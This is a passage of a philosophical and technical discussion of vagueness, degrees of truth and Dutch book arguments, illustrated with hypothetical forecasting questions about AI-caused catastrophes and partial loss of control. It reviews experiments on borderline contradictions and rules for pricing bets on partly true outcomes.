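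Verities also imply something like a sharp boundary. "Either the event was a catastrophe or it was not" has verity 1, although neither half has a verity above 2/3. More surprisingly, "there is some number of deaths that is a catastrophe although one death fewer is not" also has verity 1. The claim has a verity of at most 0.014 for any particular number, but these verities add up to 1 over all the numbers from 11 to 10,000. People who adopted degrees of truth in order to deny that a single death makes the difference may not want to accept this. Supervaluationists have the same problem, since every sharpening of "catastrophe" has a cut-off.

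It is also unclear why closeness to clear truth should behave like a probability. Decock and Douven (2017) point out that Edgington doesn't explain this, and they try to do so by deriving verities from the way our concepts relate to one another in a conceptual space. It is not settled whether verities are degrees of truth. Edgington thinks they are not new truth values, and suggests that her account and the ordinary true-or-false one describe the same thing and do not compete. *Verities and truth-values* rejects that suggestion, arguing that the ordinary account conflicts with plausible principles about how the two should fit together. The chapter also argues that Edgington's case relies on a particular conception of truth. Because verities follow the laws of probability, they are easy to mistake for credences, which a later section discusses.

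### Do people reject borderline contradictions?

Fine's objection relies on the judgement that "it was a catastrophe and it was not" is plainly false. Ripley (2011), in *Contradictions at the borders*, notes that Fine, Williamson and others treat this as obvious and give little argument for it. Three groups of researchers have tested this judgement with ordinary speakers, with mixed results.

Alxatib and Pelletier (2011), in *The Psychology of Vagueness*, showed 76 students at Simon Fraser University in Canada a picture of five men in a police line-up, with heights from 5 feet 4 inches to 6 feet 6 inches. The students marked statements about each man as true, false or "can't tell". For the man in the middle, who was 5 feet 11 inches, the answers were as follows:

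| Statement about the 5'11" man | True | False | Can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| He is tall | 46.1% | 44.7% | 9.2% |
| He is not tall | 25.0% | 67.1% | 7.9% |
| He is tall and not tall | 44.7% | 40.8% | 14.5% |
| He is neither tall nor not tall | 53.9% | 42.1% | 3.9% |

So slightly more students accepted the contradiction than rejected it. Far fewer accepted it for the shortest and tallest men, which suggests that the students weren't answering at random. These results count against Fine's premise, but they don't support the minimum rule either. Only 3.9% of the students called both "he is tall" and "he is not tall" true. Of those who accepted "tall and not tall", about a third said that each half was false on its own. Under the minimum rule, or any other reasonable rule for "and", the whole statement can't be truer than either half.

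Alxatib and Pelletier explain this by suggesting that "tall" has a strict meaning (tall on every sharpening) and a loose one (tall on at least one). Listeners normally assume the speaker means the strict one because it is more informative, so they deny that the man is tall and also deny that he is not. Nobody could be both strictly tall and strictly not tall, so listeners who hear "tall and not tall" switch to the loose meaning, under which the sentence describes a borderline case. If this is right, people who accept the sentence aren't accepting a contradiction, and their answers give degree theorists little support.

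Ripley showed 149 students at the University of North Carolina seven pictures of a circle and a square, with the circle closer to the square in each successive picture. Each student rated one sentence, such as "The circle is near the square and it isn't near the square", for all seven pictures, from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree). About half of them (76) agreed most in the middle of the series and less towards the ends. Only 14 gave every picture the lowest rating, as someone who rejects all contradictions should.

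Most of Ripley's students agreed with a contradiction more strongly than fuzzy logic's minimum rule seems to allow. Under that rule, a contradiction can be at most half true, which would correspond to the scale's midpoint of 4. But most students gave at least one picture a 6 or 7, and the average of each student's highest rating was 5.3. Averaging the ratings for each picture hid this, because students disagreed about which picture was the clearest borderline case, and the highest average for any picture was only 4.1. A fuzzy theorist could say that a 7 sometimes expresses agreement with a half-truth, but would then need to explain what kind of scale could pick out half-truths.

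Ripley also tried a shorter sentence, "The circle both is and isn't near the square", in which "near the square" appears only once. Students agreed with it about as much as with the longer one, so they can't simply have been using the phrase with two different meanings. He thinks the two best explanations are that people's standards shift as they judge each half of the sentence, and that some contradictions are true. He defends the second view.

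Serchuk and colleagues got a result closer to what Fine would expect. They asked 350 Calgary students to imagine a borderline case. About half imagined a woman called Susan who is somewhere between clearly rich and clearly not rich, and the rest imagined a similar case with "heavy". The students chose from six answers, including "true", "false", "partially true and partially false", "both true and false" and "not true, but also not false". For "Susan is rich and Susan is not rich" and the "heavy" version, 56% chose "false" and 19% chose "true". Only 9% chose "partially true and partially false", the answer that best fits the minimum rule. When the second half of the sentence was "it is not the case that Susan is rich", 71% chose "false".

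The same students did not follow ordinary logic either. "Either Susan is rich or Susan is not rich" is true on every sharpening, so it is true under Fine's theory. But only 32% called it true, and 39% called it false. Even for a simple statement like "Susan is rich", just 22% chose "partially true and partially false", compared with 30% for "not true, but also not false".

The experiments differ in several ways that could explain the gap between 45% and 19%. Alxatib and Pelletier's students saw a man and chose from three answers, while Serchuk and colleagues' students imagined a woman and chose from six. Ripley asked about agreement, which isn't quite the same as truth. People also rarely need to judge sentences like these, so their answers may reveal little about what "tall" or "rich" means.

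The three experiments weaken the objection from contradictions, because many speakers don't find contradictions plainly false. They don't support the minimum rule either, since its predictions failed in different ways in all three. None of the researchers asked about equal cases, such as whether one of two men of the same height is tall and the other is not. The objection seems stronger for these cases, because it is hard to imagine a judge telling two groups of forecasters that one 100-death accident was a catastrophe and an identical one was not.

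### Writing questions with more than one clause

A forecasting site has to name its rule for "and" before anyone forecasts, but it doesn't have to decide which logic is right. In the accident with 100 deaths, the result ranges from 0.13 to 0.33 depending on which of the three rules is used, so a judge who chose the rule after the event could favour one side without changing any of the facts. Lawry describes models of truth as conventions for interpreting a language, and a site can likewise treat its combination rule as a convention and state it in the fine print.

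The site should also make sure that a question and its negation add up to 1. If "Will AI cause a catastrophe?" resolves to 1/3, "Will AI not cause a catastrophe?" should resolve to 2/3. Otherwise, a trader who could buy or sell both might make a guaranteed profit. If the question has a single clause, the site can just subtract its degree from 1. If it has several, the rule for "or" must match the rule for "and". The negation of "catastrophic and AI-caused" is "not catastrophic or not AI-caused", whose parts have degrees of 0.67 and 0.2. The minimum rule for "and" gives 0.33 for the original question, and the maximum rule for "or" gives 0.67 for the negation, so the two add up to 1. With Łukasiewicz's "or", the negation would get 0.87, and the two would add up to 1.2.

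Splitting a question into cases is a harder test. Suppose the site has one question about catastrophes that AI caused and another about catastrophes that AI didn't cause. The two answers should add up to 0.33, the degree to which the event was a catastrophe.

| Rule | Catastrophic and AI-caused | Catastrophic and not AI-caused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Product | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
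| Łukasiewicz | 0.13 | 0 | 0.13 |

Only the product rule passes. It is probably the best choice for a site that has to grade several clauses about separate matters. It works badly for clauses that overlap, because it lowers the result each time the same doubt comes up, and for clauses that exclude each other, because it gives the combination a positive degree when they can't both be true. The question writer should remove or merge such clauses.

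Grading only one clause is usually simpler. If the fine print counts an event as AI-caused whenever the official investigation names an AI system as the main cause, that clause is either true or false. All three rules then give the same answer, which is the degree of "catastrophic" if the clause is true and 0 if it is false. The invented site does this, so the 100 deaths still count as an AI-caused catastrophe to degree 1/3. The drawback is that the degree can jump suddenly when the investigators are almost evenly divided about the cause.

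Alternatively, the site can count only the deaths that the AI system's error caused. If investigators conclude that 20 of the 100 people would have died even without the error, the site can put the other 80 on its scale and get a degree of 0.30. This method needs no rule for "and", but it works only when investigators can separate the deaths in this way. They may be able to do that for a power cut, by comparing it with a shorter one, but perhaps not for a chemical leak that needed both a software error and an inattentive operator.

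## Forecasting an outcome that can be partly true

With a published scale, forecasters know how true "AI caused a catastrophe" would be for any death toll, but they still have to turn their uncertainty about the toll into one number. In the invented case, the forecaster gives an 80% chance to no event, 12% to 100 deaths (degree 1/3), 5% to 1,000 (degree 2/3) and 3% to 10,000 (degree 1).

Zadeh gave a way to combine the two sets of numbers in 1968, three years after his paper on fuzzy sets. He defined the probability of a fuzzy event as its average grade of membership over all the possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability. In symbols, P(A) = ∫ μ(x) dP, where μ(x) is the degree to which outcome x belongs to A. With only four outcomes, the integral is a short sum:

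0.12 × 1/3 + 0.05 × 2/3 + 0.03 × 1 = 0.103

On this definition, the forecaster should state 10.3%, which is the average degree of truth across her four outcomes, weighted by probability. This is the statement's expected degree of truth in the statistical sense, although none of the four outcomes would make it true to degree 0.103.

The philosopher Peter Milne remarks in *Betting on Fuzzy and Many-valued Propositions* that nothing in this calculation is really fuzzy. The probabilities are ordinary probabilities of death tolls, and the scale just assigns a number to each toll. The forecaster only needs a probability for every statement of the form "the degree will be at most 1/3", which on the invented scale means "at most 100 people will die".

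Smith also uses this formula as an account of belief, holding that a person's degree of belief in a statement is her expectation of its degree of truth. Once investigators have confirmed 100 deaths, the forecaster has no uncertainty left, and her degree of belief in "this was a catastrophe" should equal the statement's degree of truth, 1/3. If the question is whether at least 1,000 people will die, there is no vagueness, and her degree of belief is an ordinary probability of 8%. The formula also covers cases that involve both uncertainty and vagueness.

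He thinks there has to be a single number because he understands a degree of belief as the strength of a tendency to act. Someone who wonders whether a dog is dangerous may be unsure both how it will behave and what counts as dangerous, but when it barks she can only do one thing. Some philosophers reply that belief about vague matters is a different kind of belief, a view discussed in the next section. A forecasting site can use the formula without settling that dispute, as long as its users know to give an expected degree of truth.

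### Experts who only seem to disagree

The forecaster's beliefs about deaths also imply a 20% chance of at least 100 deaths, 8% of at least 1,000 and 3% of at least 10,000. Her 10.3% is the average of these three figures. An event with 100 deaths passes one of the three thresholds and an event with 1,000 passes two, so the share of thresholds an event passes equals its degree. Someone who finds degrees of truth puzzling could therefore forecast several thresholds, evenly spaced on the logarithmic scale, and average the probabilities.

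The number she states depends heavily on the scale. The table applies her beliefs to the six scales from the earlier section on "catastrophic".

| Scale | Expected degree of truth |
|---|---|
| Logarithmic, 10 to 10,000 (the invented scale) | 10.3% |
| Logarithmic, 50 to 1,000,000 | 4.0% |
| Straight line in deaths, 10 to 10,000 | 3.6% |
| The imagined respondent | 9.6% |
| Ragin's method, crossover at 316 | 9.7% |
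| Ragin's method, crossover at 50 | 14.2% |

Suppose one expert puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 14% and another puts it at 4%. They may have the same beliefs about what AI will do and differ only about what counts as a catastrophe, in which case arguing about AI capabilities won't bring their estimates closer. Asking both for the chance that AI causes at least 1,000 deaths would test this. If they both say 8%, they disagree only about the meaning of "catastrophe".

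Different risks can also produce the same forecast. On the invented scale, a 31% chance of 100 deaths and a 10.3% chance of 10,000 deaths both give a forecast of 10.3%. *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Rational Decision*, a reply to Smith, uses an example to argue that two people with the same preferences and the same overall degree of belief can rationally make different decisions. If so, a site has another reason to collect forecasts of the death toll as well.

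If the site hasn't published a scale, the forecaster also has to guess which one the judge will use. If she thinks the two logarithmic scales in the table are equally likely, she should state 7.1%, the average of 10.3% and 4.0%.

### Milne's bets

Instead of the average, she could state the most likely degree, which is 0, or the chance that the statement will be more true than false, which is 8%. Milne defends the average with a Dutch book argument. A Dutch book is a set of bets that someone considers fair individually but that together are certain to lose her money. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, the usual conclusion of such arguments is that credences should obey the laws of probability.

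In an ordinary bet on a statement A, at price p and with stake S, the bettor pays pS and collects S if A is true. She gains (1 − p)S if A is true and loses pS if it is false. Milne writes both results as (v(A) − p)S, where v(A) is 1 for true and 0 for false. He then allows v(A) to be any degree of truth, so that the bet pays more the truer A turns out to be. With a stake of $100 and a price of 0.103, the forecaster's bet on a catastrophe works out as follows:

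| Outcome | She collects | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| No event | $0 | −$10.33 |
| 100 deaths | $33.33 | +$23.00 |
| 1,000 deaths | $66.67 | +$56.33 |
| 10,000 deaths | $100 | +$89.67 |

The gains and losses cancel out when weighted by her credences. Milne's argument starts instead from only one assumption, that she would take either side of a bet at the price she calls fair. Milne then looks for prices that guarantee her a loss.

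Her price must lie between 0 and 1. At a price of 1.1 she would pay $110 for a bet that can never return more than $100, and at a price of −0.1 she would pay somebody $10 to take the bet from her. Milne shows that partial truth adds no further restrictions. If A is true to degree x, her gain is x times what she would gain if A were true, plus (1 − x) times what she would gain if A were false. After 100 deaths, for example, one third of $89.67 and two thirds of −$10.33 add up to $23. Her gain when A is partly true always lies between those two amounts, so a bet loses at every degree of truth only if it loses both when A is true and when A is false, and the ordinary argument already covers such bets.

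The next law is that the probabilities of "A and B" and "A or B" must add up to the same total as the separate probabilities of A and B. Suppose the forecaster is betting on the deadliest industrial accident of 2030, with $100 at stake on each bet. She prices "it will be catastrophic" at 0.30, "AI will cause it" at 0.20, "both" at 0.10 and "at least one of these" at 0.45. Someone can sell her the bets on "both" and "at least one" for $55 and buy the other two from her for $50. If the accident turns out to be catastrophic to degree 1/3 and AI-caused to degree 0.8, then under the minimum rule she receives $33.33 on "both" and $80 on "at least one". She owes the same amounts on the bets she sold, so she loses $5. She would lose the same $5 at any other degrees, and under the product and Łukasiewicz rules, because in all three systems the degrees of "A and B" and "A or B" add up to the same total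 as the separate degrees of A and B.

To derive the expected degree of truth, Milne uses the fact that "the degree is exactly 1/3" is plainly true or false, even when "it was a catastrophe" is neither. A bet on "it was a catastrophe, and to degree exactly 1/3" pays a third of the stake if 100 people die and nothing otherwise. It is worth a third of a bet on "the degree is exactly 1/3", which costs 0.12, so its price must be 0.04. The same reasoning gives 0.033 for degree 2/3 and 0.03 for degree 1. Together these bets pay exactly what a bet on "catastrophe" pays, so "catastrophe" must cost the sum of their prices, 0.103.

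A forecaster who departs from this figure can lose money whatever happens. Suppose she keeps the same credences about deaths but prices "catastrophe" at 0.15. Someone sells her that bet for $15 and buys three bets from her at prices that match her credences. He pays $4 for a bet that pays $33.33 after 100 deaths, $3.33 for one that pays $66.67 after 1,000, and $3 for one that pays $100 after 10,000. In every case she collects on her bet exactly what she owes on the other three, so she loses the $4.67 difference between the $15 she paid and the $10.33 she received.

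Milne proves this in full for Łukasiewicz's logic with a finite number of degrees. For a continuous scale, he divides the degrees into bands. Suppose the forecaster's 12% covers tolls from 100 up to 1,000, her 5% covers tolls from 1,000 up to 10,000, and her 3% covers anything higher. Counting every event at the bottom of its band gives an expected degree of 10.3%, and counting every event at the top gives 16%. Her price has to lie in that range, which shrinks as the bands get narrower.

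### What counts as certain

The laws also require a price of 1 for logical truths and 0 for contradictions, but the choice of logic determines which statements those are. Under the maximum rule for "or", "AI will cause a catastrophe or it won't" is only 2/3 true after 100 or 1,000 deaths, and the forecaster's expected degree of truth for it is 94.3%. Under the minimum rule for "and", her expected degree for the contradiction "AI will cause a catastrophe and it won't" is 5.7%. With Łukasiewicz's strong "and" and the matching "or", her expected degree is 100% for the "or" statement and 0% for the contradiction.

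In his review of Smith's book, Williams finds it implausible that anyone should have some confidence in an outright contradiction. He also sees a conflict within Smith's theory. Smith defines "follows from" so that "it was a catastrophe or it wasn't" is a logical truth, although it may be only half true. We normally think people should be certain of logical truths, but on Smith's account of belief, someone who knows that a statement is half true should have a credence of 1/2 in it. Williams says the logic that fits this account of belief is a different one, in which a conclusion follows from a premise only if it can never be less true than the premise.

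These odd results come from the minimum and maximum rules. A forecasting site can use expected degrees of truth without adopting those rules if it asks about a single clause and subtracts that clause's expected degree from 1 to get the expected degree of its denial.

### The results of Paris and Mundici

Milne's argument is one case of a more general result that grew out of the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti's work. *Strict Coherence on Many-Valued Events*, by Flaminio, Hosni and Montagna, describes his set-up. A bookmaker publishes a price for each of several events, and a gambler chooses the stakes. The stakes may be negative, so the gambler can take either side of a bet. The prices are coherent if no choice of stakes guarantees the bookmaker a loss. De Finetti proved that prices are coherent exactly when they fit some assignment of probabilities that obeys the usual laws.

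*A note on the Dutch Book method* (Jeff Paris, 2001) gives a general proof that also works for several logics other than the ordinary one. *Bookmaking over infinite-valued events* (Daniele Mundici, 2006) extends the approach to Łukasiewicz's logic with a continuum of degrees. *Probability and nonclassical logic* (Williams, 2013) explains the general result that someone is safe from a Dutch book exactly when her credences are weighted averages of the truth values the statements could have. *Nonclassical Probability and Convex Hulls* (Bradley, 2017) describes rational credences more simply as lying "in between" the possible truth values.

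Someone who states expected degrees is safe from a guaranteed loss, and this is easy to show. If all her prices come from the same credences, every bet and every combination of bets has an average gain of zero, so none can lose in every case. Proving that all other prices can be exploited is harder.

Because the result is so general, it is less useful for defending degrees of truth. The theorem requires a number for each outcome but provides no way to choose it. Suppose the site used only three truth values and called both 100 and 1,000 deaths "borderline". Williams describes three ways to treat a borderline statement, depending on whether someone who knew everything would reject it, accept it fully or be half confident in it. The forecaster should then state 3%, 20% or 11.5%, respectively. Each forecast is safe from a Dutch book if the bets pay out according to the same treatment.

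Supervaluationism gives a stranger result if a bet pays only when the statement is true on every sharpening. A bet on "AI will cause a catastrophe" is then worth 3% of its full payout, and a bet on "AI will not cause a catastrophe" is worth 80%. The two add up to only 83% because neither bet pays if there are 100 or 1,000 deaths. A bet on "Either it will or it won't" is still worth 100%. These values follow the rules for what statisticians call belief functions, which allow the values of a statement and its denial to add up to less than 100%. To make them add up to 100%, a site would need different payouts, such as the degrees on the invented scale.

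Flaminio and colleagues study a stricter condition, under which every set of bets that could lose money must also have some chance of making money. They show that it rules out a price of 0 for anything except a contradiction. A forecaster who gives a catastrophe a 0% chance would have to sell the bet for nothing, so she could lose money but never make any. De Finetti didn't think the stricter condition was necessary, but it is sensible advice for rare disasters. On the invented scale, it means that nobody should state exactly 0% while an event with more than 10 deaths remains possible.

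### If people partly lose control

Some of the most useful forecasts are conditional, such as "If people lose control of an AI system before 2031, will AI cause a catastrophe?" An ordinary conditional bet goes ahead only if the condition is true, and otherwise everyone gets their money back. But a loss of control can be partial. Milne handles this with the payoff v(B)(v(A) − p)S, where B is the condition. If people lose control to degree 1/2, the bet goes ahead at half the stake.

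Suppose the forecaster believes that an event with 100 deaths would come from an ordinary malfunction with no loss of control, and that the larger events would involve some loss of control. She also gives a 10% chance to a partial loss of control that hurts nobody.

| Outcome | Credence | Degree of lost control | Degree of catastrophe | Result of a $100 bet at 0.444 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No loss of control | 82% | 0 | 0 or 1/3 | $0 |
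| Partial loss, no deaths | 10% | 1/2 | 0 | −$22.22 |
| Partial loss, 1,000 deaths | 5% | 1/2 | 2/3 | +$11.11 |
| Complete loss, 10,000 deaths | 3% | 1 | 1 | +$55.56 |

The fair price is the expected product of the two degrees, divided by the expected degree of the condition. The expected product is (0.05 × 1/2 × 2/3) + (0.03 × 1 × 1) = 0.047, and the expected degree of the condition is (0.10 × 1/2) + (0.05 × 1/2) + (0.03 × 1) = 0.105. Dividing gives 44%, the same result as Zadeh's definition of conditional probability.

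"If control is partly lost" could mean "if people lose control to any extent", which is either true or false. In that case, all three outcomes with some loss of control count in full, and the answer falls to 35% because the harmless partial loss has more weight. The question writer should specify which meaning the site intends.

Milne's payoff multiplies the two degrees, which amounts to using the product rule for "and". He points out that other rules could be used, but that conditional forecasts would then break the laws of probability. With the minimum rule, the forecaster would say that if control is lost, the chance of a catastrophe is 52% and the chance of no catastrophe is 63%, for a total of 116%. With Łukasiewicz's rule, the figures are 37% and 48%, for a total of 84%. Only the product rule always gives 100%. This is a second reason for a site to prefer the product rule, which was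 also the only one that worked for splitting a question into cases.

Even under the product rule, as Williams discusses, the probability of a statement given itself can be less than 1. On the forecaster's original beliefs, the answer to "If AI causes a catastrophe, will AI cause a catastrophe?" is 63%. This makes some sense as an answer to how complete a catastrophe is likely to be if one happens, but the wording doesn't suggest that reading. Williams also imagines someone who is certain that a statement is exactly half true. For her, the probability of the statement given itself is 1/2, the same as its unconditional probability, so the statement is independent of itself by the usual definition.

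Williams uses the same formula as a rule for updating beliefs. Suppose the forecaster learns only that people lost control of an AI system, not how badly. She multiplies her credence in each outcome by the degree to which control is lost there, then scales the results up to total 100%. Her credence in the harmless partial loss rises from 10% to 48%, in the 1,000 deaths from 5% to 24%, and in the 10,000 deaths from 3% to 29%. Williams admits that the betting argument for this rule gives little guidance when the new information is only partly true. In practice the forecaster would do better to find out how much harm was done in regaining control, and update on that.

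### Other ways to pay a half-truth

Milne's conclusion depends on the payoff he chose, as he acknowledges in a footnote. A bet could pay (f(v(A)) − p)S, where f is any function that rises steadily from 0 to 1. If the site paid the square of the degree, for example, it would pay 1/9 of the stake for 100 deaths and 4/9 for 1,000, and the forecaster's fair price would be 6.6%. If the site paid the square root, her fair price would be 14.0%. Neither price exposes her to a sure loss.

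Milne calls such results distorted because a statement's probability could be lower than its lowest possible degree of truth. Someone certain that exactly 100 people would die would know that "catastrophe" was true to degree 1/3, but the squared payoff would make her price a bet on it at 1/9. This complaint is fair if the price is supposed to measure expected truth, but it doesn't show that a bet must pay in proportion to truth, which was the assumption in question.

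For a forecasting site, the difficulty is again mostly one of choosing a scale. Paying the square of the degree of truth for a single clause is the same as squaring every degree on the scale and paying the result. The site has to choose a scale anyway, so it may as well choose the one it wants and pay the degree directly.

If a question has several clauses, the site has to make any such adjustment before it combines them. Suppose an event is a catastrophe to degree 2/3 and AI caused it to degree 1/2. Under the product rule, "an AI-caused catastrophe" and "a catastrophe that AI didn't cause" both have degree 1/3. If the site squares the final degrees, bets on these two outcomes together pay 2/9 of the stake, while a bet on "catastrophe" pays 4/9. The payouts on the parts add up to the payout on the whole for every split only if the site pays the degree itself.

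Two papers change the method more deeply. *Coherence in the aggregate* (Flaminio, Godo and Hosni, 2015) presents a betting method for partly true events that leads to belief functions instead of ordinary probabilities. *On the Expected Value of Fuzzy Events* generalises Zadeh's average to a family of measures that must not fall when the degrees rise, but need not add up in the usual way. A forecaster therefore has to know how the site pays before applying any of these theorems. If the judge rounds every degree to the nearest whole number, an event with 1,000 deaths counts as a yes and one with 100 as a no, so she should state 8%.

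Williams raises a related problem about belief. Suppose someone who knows a statement is half true should be half confident in it, but bets on half-truths pay nothing. If she bets according to her credence, she will pay 50 cents on the dollar for a bet that is certain to pay nothing. Williams suggests several reasons why the right credence and the right payout might have to match, without choosing among them. A site can avoid the problem by asking forecasters for expected payouts and leaving open whether these are degrees of belief.

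Another argument is based on accuracy instead of bets. Suppose a forecaster gives 30% to "AI will cause a catastrophe" and 50% to "AI will not". The two statements' degrees of truth always add up to 1, but her credences add up to 0.8. If she raises both by ten percentage points, to 40% and 60%, she gets closer to the true degrees whatever happens, by the usual measure of squared distance. Williams explains that this argument, like the Dutch book, rules out any credences that aren't weighted averages of the possible truth values. It also depends on assigning the right degree of truth to each outcome, because it measures distance from those degrees.

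### Whether one number can set a fair price

*Nonclassical probability, convex hulls and Dutch books* criticises an earlier step in the argument. Dutch book arguments assume that a person's credence is her fair price for a bet. This is easy to justify with two truth values, because a credence of 1/3 in a statement leaves 2/3 for its falsity, and that is enough to calculate the average payout. With three or more values, we need more information. Suppose a bet pays $12 if a statement is true, $6 if it is half true and nothing if it is false. Someone whose credence in the statement is 1/3 will supposedly accept a fair price of $4. But her average payout also depends on how likely she thinks a half-truth is, which we can't work out from the 1/3 alone. If she has no reason to accept the price, the fact that she would lose money at that price doesn't show that she is irrational.

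This is a serious objection to using the betting argument to discover what a single degree of belief must be. The best answer, which the same paper develops, is to start with a separate credence for each truth value. The fair price of a bet is then the sum of these credences, each multiplied by what the bet pays at that value. If someone's prices, calculated this way, violate the relevant laws of probability, there is a set of bets that she considers fair but that together lose her money in every case.

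The forecaster in the invented case already works like this. She starts with a credence in each of the four outcomes and only then calculates 10.3%. She accepts that price because it makes her average gain zero, so her reason doesn't depend on her having a single credence of 10.3% in a vague statement. The answer does make the Dutch book less important, because calculating her average gain already gives the expected degree.

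The paper also shows that someone's expected degrees of truth can obey all the laws even when the probabilities behind them are inconsistent. Under the maximum rule, whenever a statement is completely true, "either this statement is true or it isn't" is completely true as well. The paper describes someone who gives a 3/4 chance to the first statement being completely true, but only a 1/2 chance to the "either/or" statement being completely true. She will buy a bet for 75 cents that pays $1 if the first is completely true, and sell a bet for 50 cents that pays $1 if the second is. She then loses at least 25 cents whatever happens, yet her expected degrees of truth for the two statements obey all the laws. A forecaster on the invented site would make a similar mistake by giving an 8% chance to at least 1,000 deaths and a 9% chance to at least 10,000. The site can detect this mistake only if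 forecasters give probabilities for the thresholds as well as the expected degree.

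## Telling degrees of truth from degrees of belief

Two very different situations can lead to the same forecast. Suppose the AI-run chemical plant has already leaked, and doctors are certain that exactly 100 people will die. Since 100 deaths are a catastrophe to degree 1/3, the forecaster should state 1/3 for "AI will cause a catastrophe". Now suppose the plant's AI system has let the pressure rise in a tank beside a city. Engineers see a one-in-three chance that the tank bursts and kills 10,000 people, and expect no deaths otherwise. The expected degree of truth is again 1/3.

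| | The leak | The tank |
|---|---|---|
| Expected degree of truth | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Expected deaths | 100 | about 3,333 |
| Chance of at least 1,000 deaths | 0 | 1/3 |
| The number once all the facts are in | 1/3 | 0 or 1 |
| The number if "catastrophe" meant at least 50 deaths | 1 | 1/3 |
| The number if "catastrophe" meant at least 1,000 deaths | 0 | 1/3 |

Inspecting the tank could change its number to 0 or 1, but no new information about the leak would change its 1/3. A definition with an exact cut-off would change the leak's number to 0 or 1, but the tank's would stay at 1/3 for any cut-off up to 10,000 deaths. The right response also differs, since the leak calls for 100 hospital beds and the tank for evacuating a city.

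### Are fuzzy degrees probabilities in disguise?

In the 1980s the statistician Dennis Lindley and the AI researcher Peter Cheeseman argued that probability could do everything fuzzy sets were supposed to do. Zadeh and the engineer Bart Kosko replied that probability concerns whether something happens, and fuzziness concerns to what degree it happens. The leak example partly supports Zadeh and Kosko, because the death toll is certain and so the 1/3 can't be the chance of some toll. If the 1/3 is a probability at all, it must be about the word.

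The linguist Lassiter (2009) develops a view of this kind, in which speakers are unsure which of many precise languages they are using. The probability that a word applies to something is the total probability of the languages in which it does. Suppose a speaker thinks three languages equally likely, and "catastrophe" means at least 50 deaths in the first, 500 in the second and 5,000 in the third. The probability that the word applies is then 1/3 for 100 deaths, 2/3 for 1,000 and 1 for 10,000, the same values as on the invented scale. The sorites paradox also loses its force, because Lassiter requires only that the probability never jump from 0 to 1 between neighbouring cases. A probability that rises gradually along the series meets this requirement.

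Wentworth similarly holds that someone can know every physical fact and still be uncertain what a sentence means. Ngo's example of the Earth seems to count against this view, because someone who is 80% confident that the Earth is a sphere would apparently have to be at least 80% confident that it has no mountains. But a defender has a good reply. In any language in which the Earth counts as a sphere, "sphere" covers slightly bumpy objects, so it doesn't follow that the Earth has no mountains.

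It is harder to say what the speaker is uncertain about. Wright (2006) describes watching a parade in which each soldier is a little shorter than the one before. He becomes less confident that the men in front of him are tall, but not because he thinks he is missing some fact about their height. Spencer (2022) discusses an argument that starts from the same observation, that a person can apparently be uncertain about a vague claim without being uncertain about anything precise. Lassiter's view requires a precise question, such as "Which language are we speaking?", but in ordinary conversation that question may have no answer.

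The philosopher John MacFarlane supports this in *How to Resist Epistemicism* (2019) with examples of what people would say. If everyone can see a row of apples and knows their widths, it is odd to say that a middling one is "probably large", and more natural to say "we could count it as large", as if making a decision. If the comparison is with a baseball of unknown size, "It's probably as large as that baseball" is fine, but "we could count it as as large as that baseball" is strange. These are one philosopher's judgements, not experimental results, but they carry over well to death tolls.

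Once the death toll from a leak is known, it sounds right to say "we could count the leak as a catastrophe." Saying "the leak is probably a catastrophe" suggests that some deaths are still uncounted.

Sometimes, though, the number is the probability that a judge will apply the word. Suppose the site will resolve the leak to yes or no but has published no cut-off, and the forecaster sees a one-in-three chance that the judge will say yes. Her 1/3 is then an ordinary credence about what another person will do, and it will become 0 or 1 once the judge rules. Lindley's side is right about such forecasts, which are common on sites that publish no scale.

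### Half-truths and coin flips

The philosopher Stephen Schiffer thinks vagueness produces its own kind of partial belief, which he calls vagueness-related partial belief. Someone who looks at a borderline bald man feels pulled both ways about whether he is bald, but she isn't guessing at a hidden answer, as she would be with a coin under a cup. Schiffer argues that this kind of belief follows different rules from ordinary partial belief.

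MacFarlane, in *The Things We (Sorta Kinda) Believe*, tests the idea with two coins. If someone is about to flip two fair coins, we should half-believe that the first will land heads and half-believe that the second will land tails. Now suppose that nobody flips them, but one is borderline shiny and the other is borderline old. We may half-believe that the one is shiny and half-believe that the other is old. The question is how strongly to believe both claims together in each case.

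| | Each part | Both parts, minimum rule | Both parts, product rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| One coin lands heads and the other tails | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| One coin is shiny and the other is old | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

For the flips, the right credence is 1/4, because the coins can land in four equally likely ways and only one of them makes the whole statement true. Someone who applied the minimum rule to her credences would pay $50 for a $100 bet that is worth $25. For the shiny coin and the old coin, MacFarlane finds 1/4 too low, because it doesn't seem irrational to half-believe the whole statement.

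The difference grows with more clauses. Suppose Sam is a borderline case of "tall", "bald", "smart" and "funny". If each word had an independent 1/2 chance of applying to him, we should be about 94% confident that he isn't all four. But Schiffer observed, and MacFarlane repeats in his 2019 paper, that we are about as torn over whether Sam is all four as we are over each one. This is a problem for Lassiter's view, on which Sam would have to pass four unknown cut-offs. It isn't decisive, because Edgington's verities also give 1/16, and one can argue that a man only halfway to each of four qualities is a poor example of someone with all of them.

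Schiffer's theory distinguishes the leak from the tank. The forecaster's 1/3 belief is entirely vagueness-related for the leak and entirely ordinary for the tank. His method also splits the forecast in the invented case, where she gives 3% to an outcome that is plainly a catastrophe and 80% to one that plainly isn't. She divides the other 17%, which covers tolls of 100 and 1,000, according to the degrees on the scale.

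| | Ordinary belief | Vagueness-related belief | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will cause a catastrophe | 3% | 7.3% | 10.3% |
| AI will not cause a catastrophe | 80% | 9.7% | 89.7% |

The four entries add up to 100%, as Schiffer requires, and the total for "catastrophe" is the expected degree of truth, which is Smith's number. For a single statement, Schiffer's theory therefore gives Smith's number and also shows how much of it comes from each source.

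The theory has trouble with compound statements. MacFarlane gives the example of "Frank is bald and Mary is tall," where we are unsure how many hairs Frank has and how tall Mary is, and some of the possibilities are borderline.

| | Ordinary, for | Ordinary, against | Vagueness-related, for | Vagueness-related, against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank is bald | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Mary is tall | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
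| Frank is bald and Mary is tall | 0.06 | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

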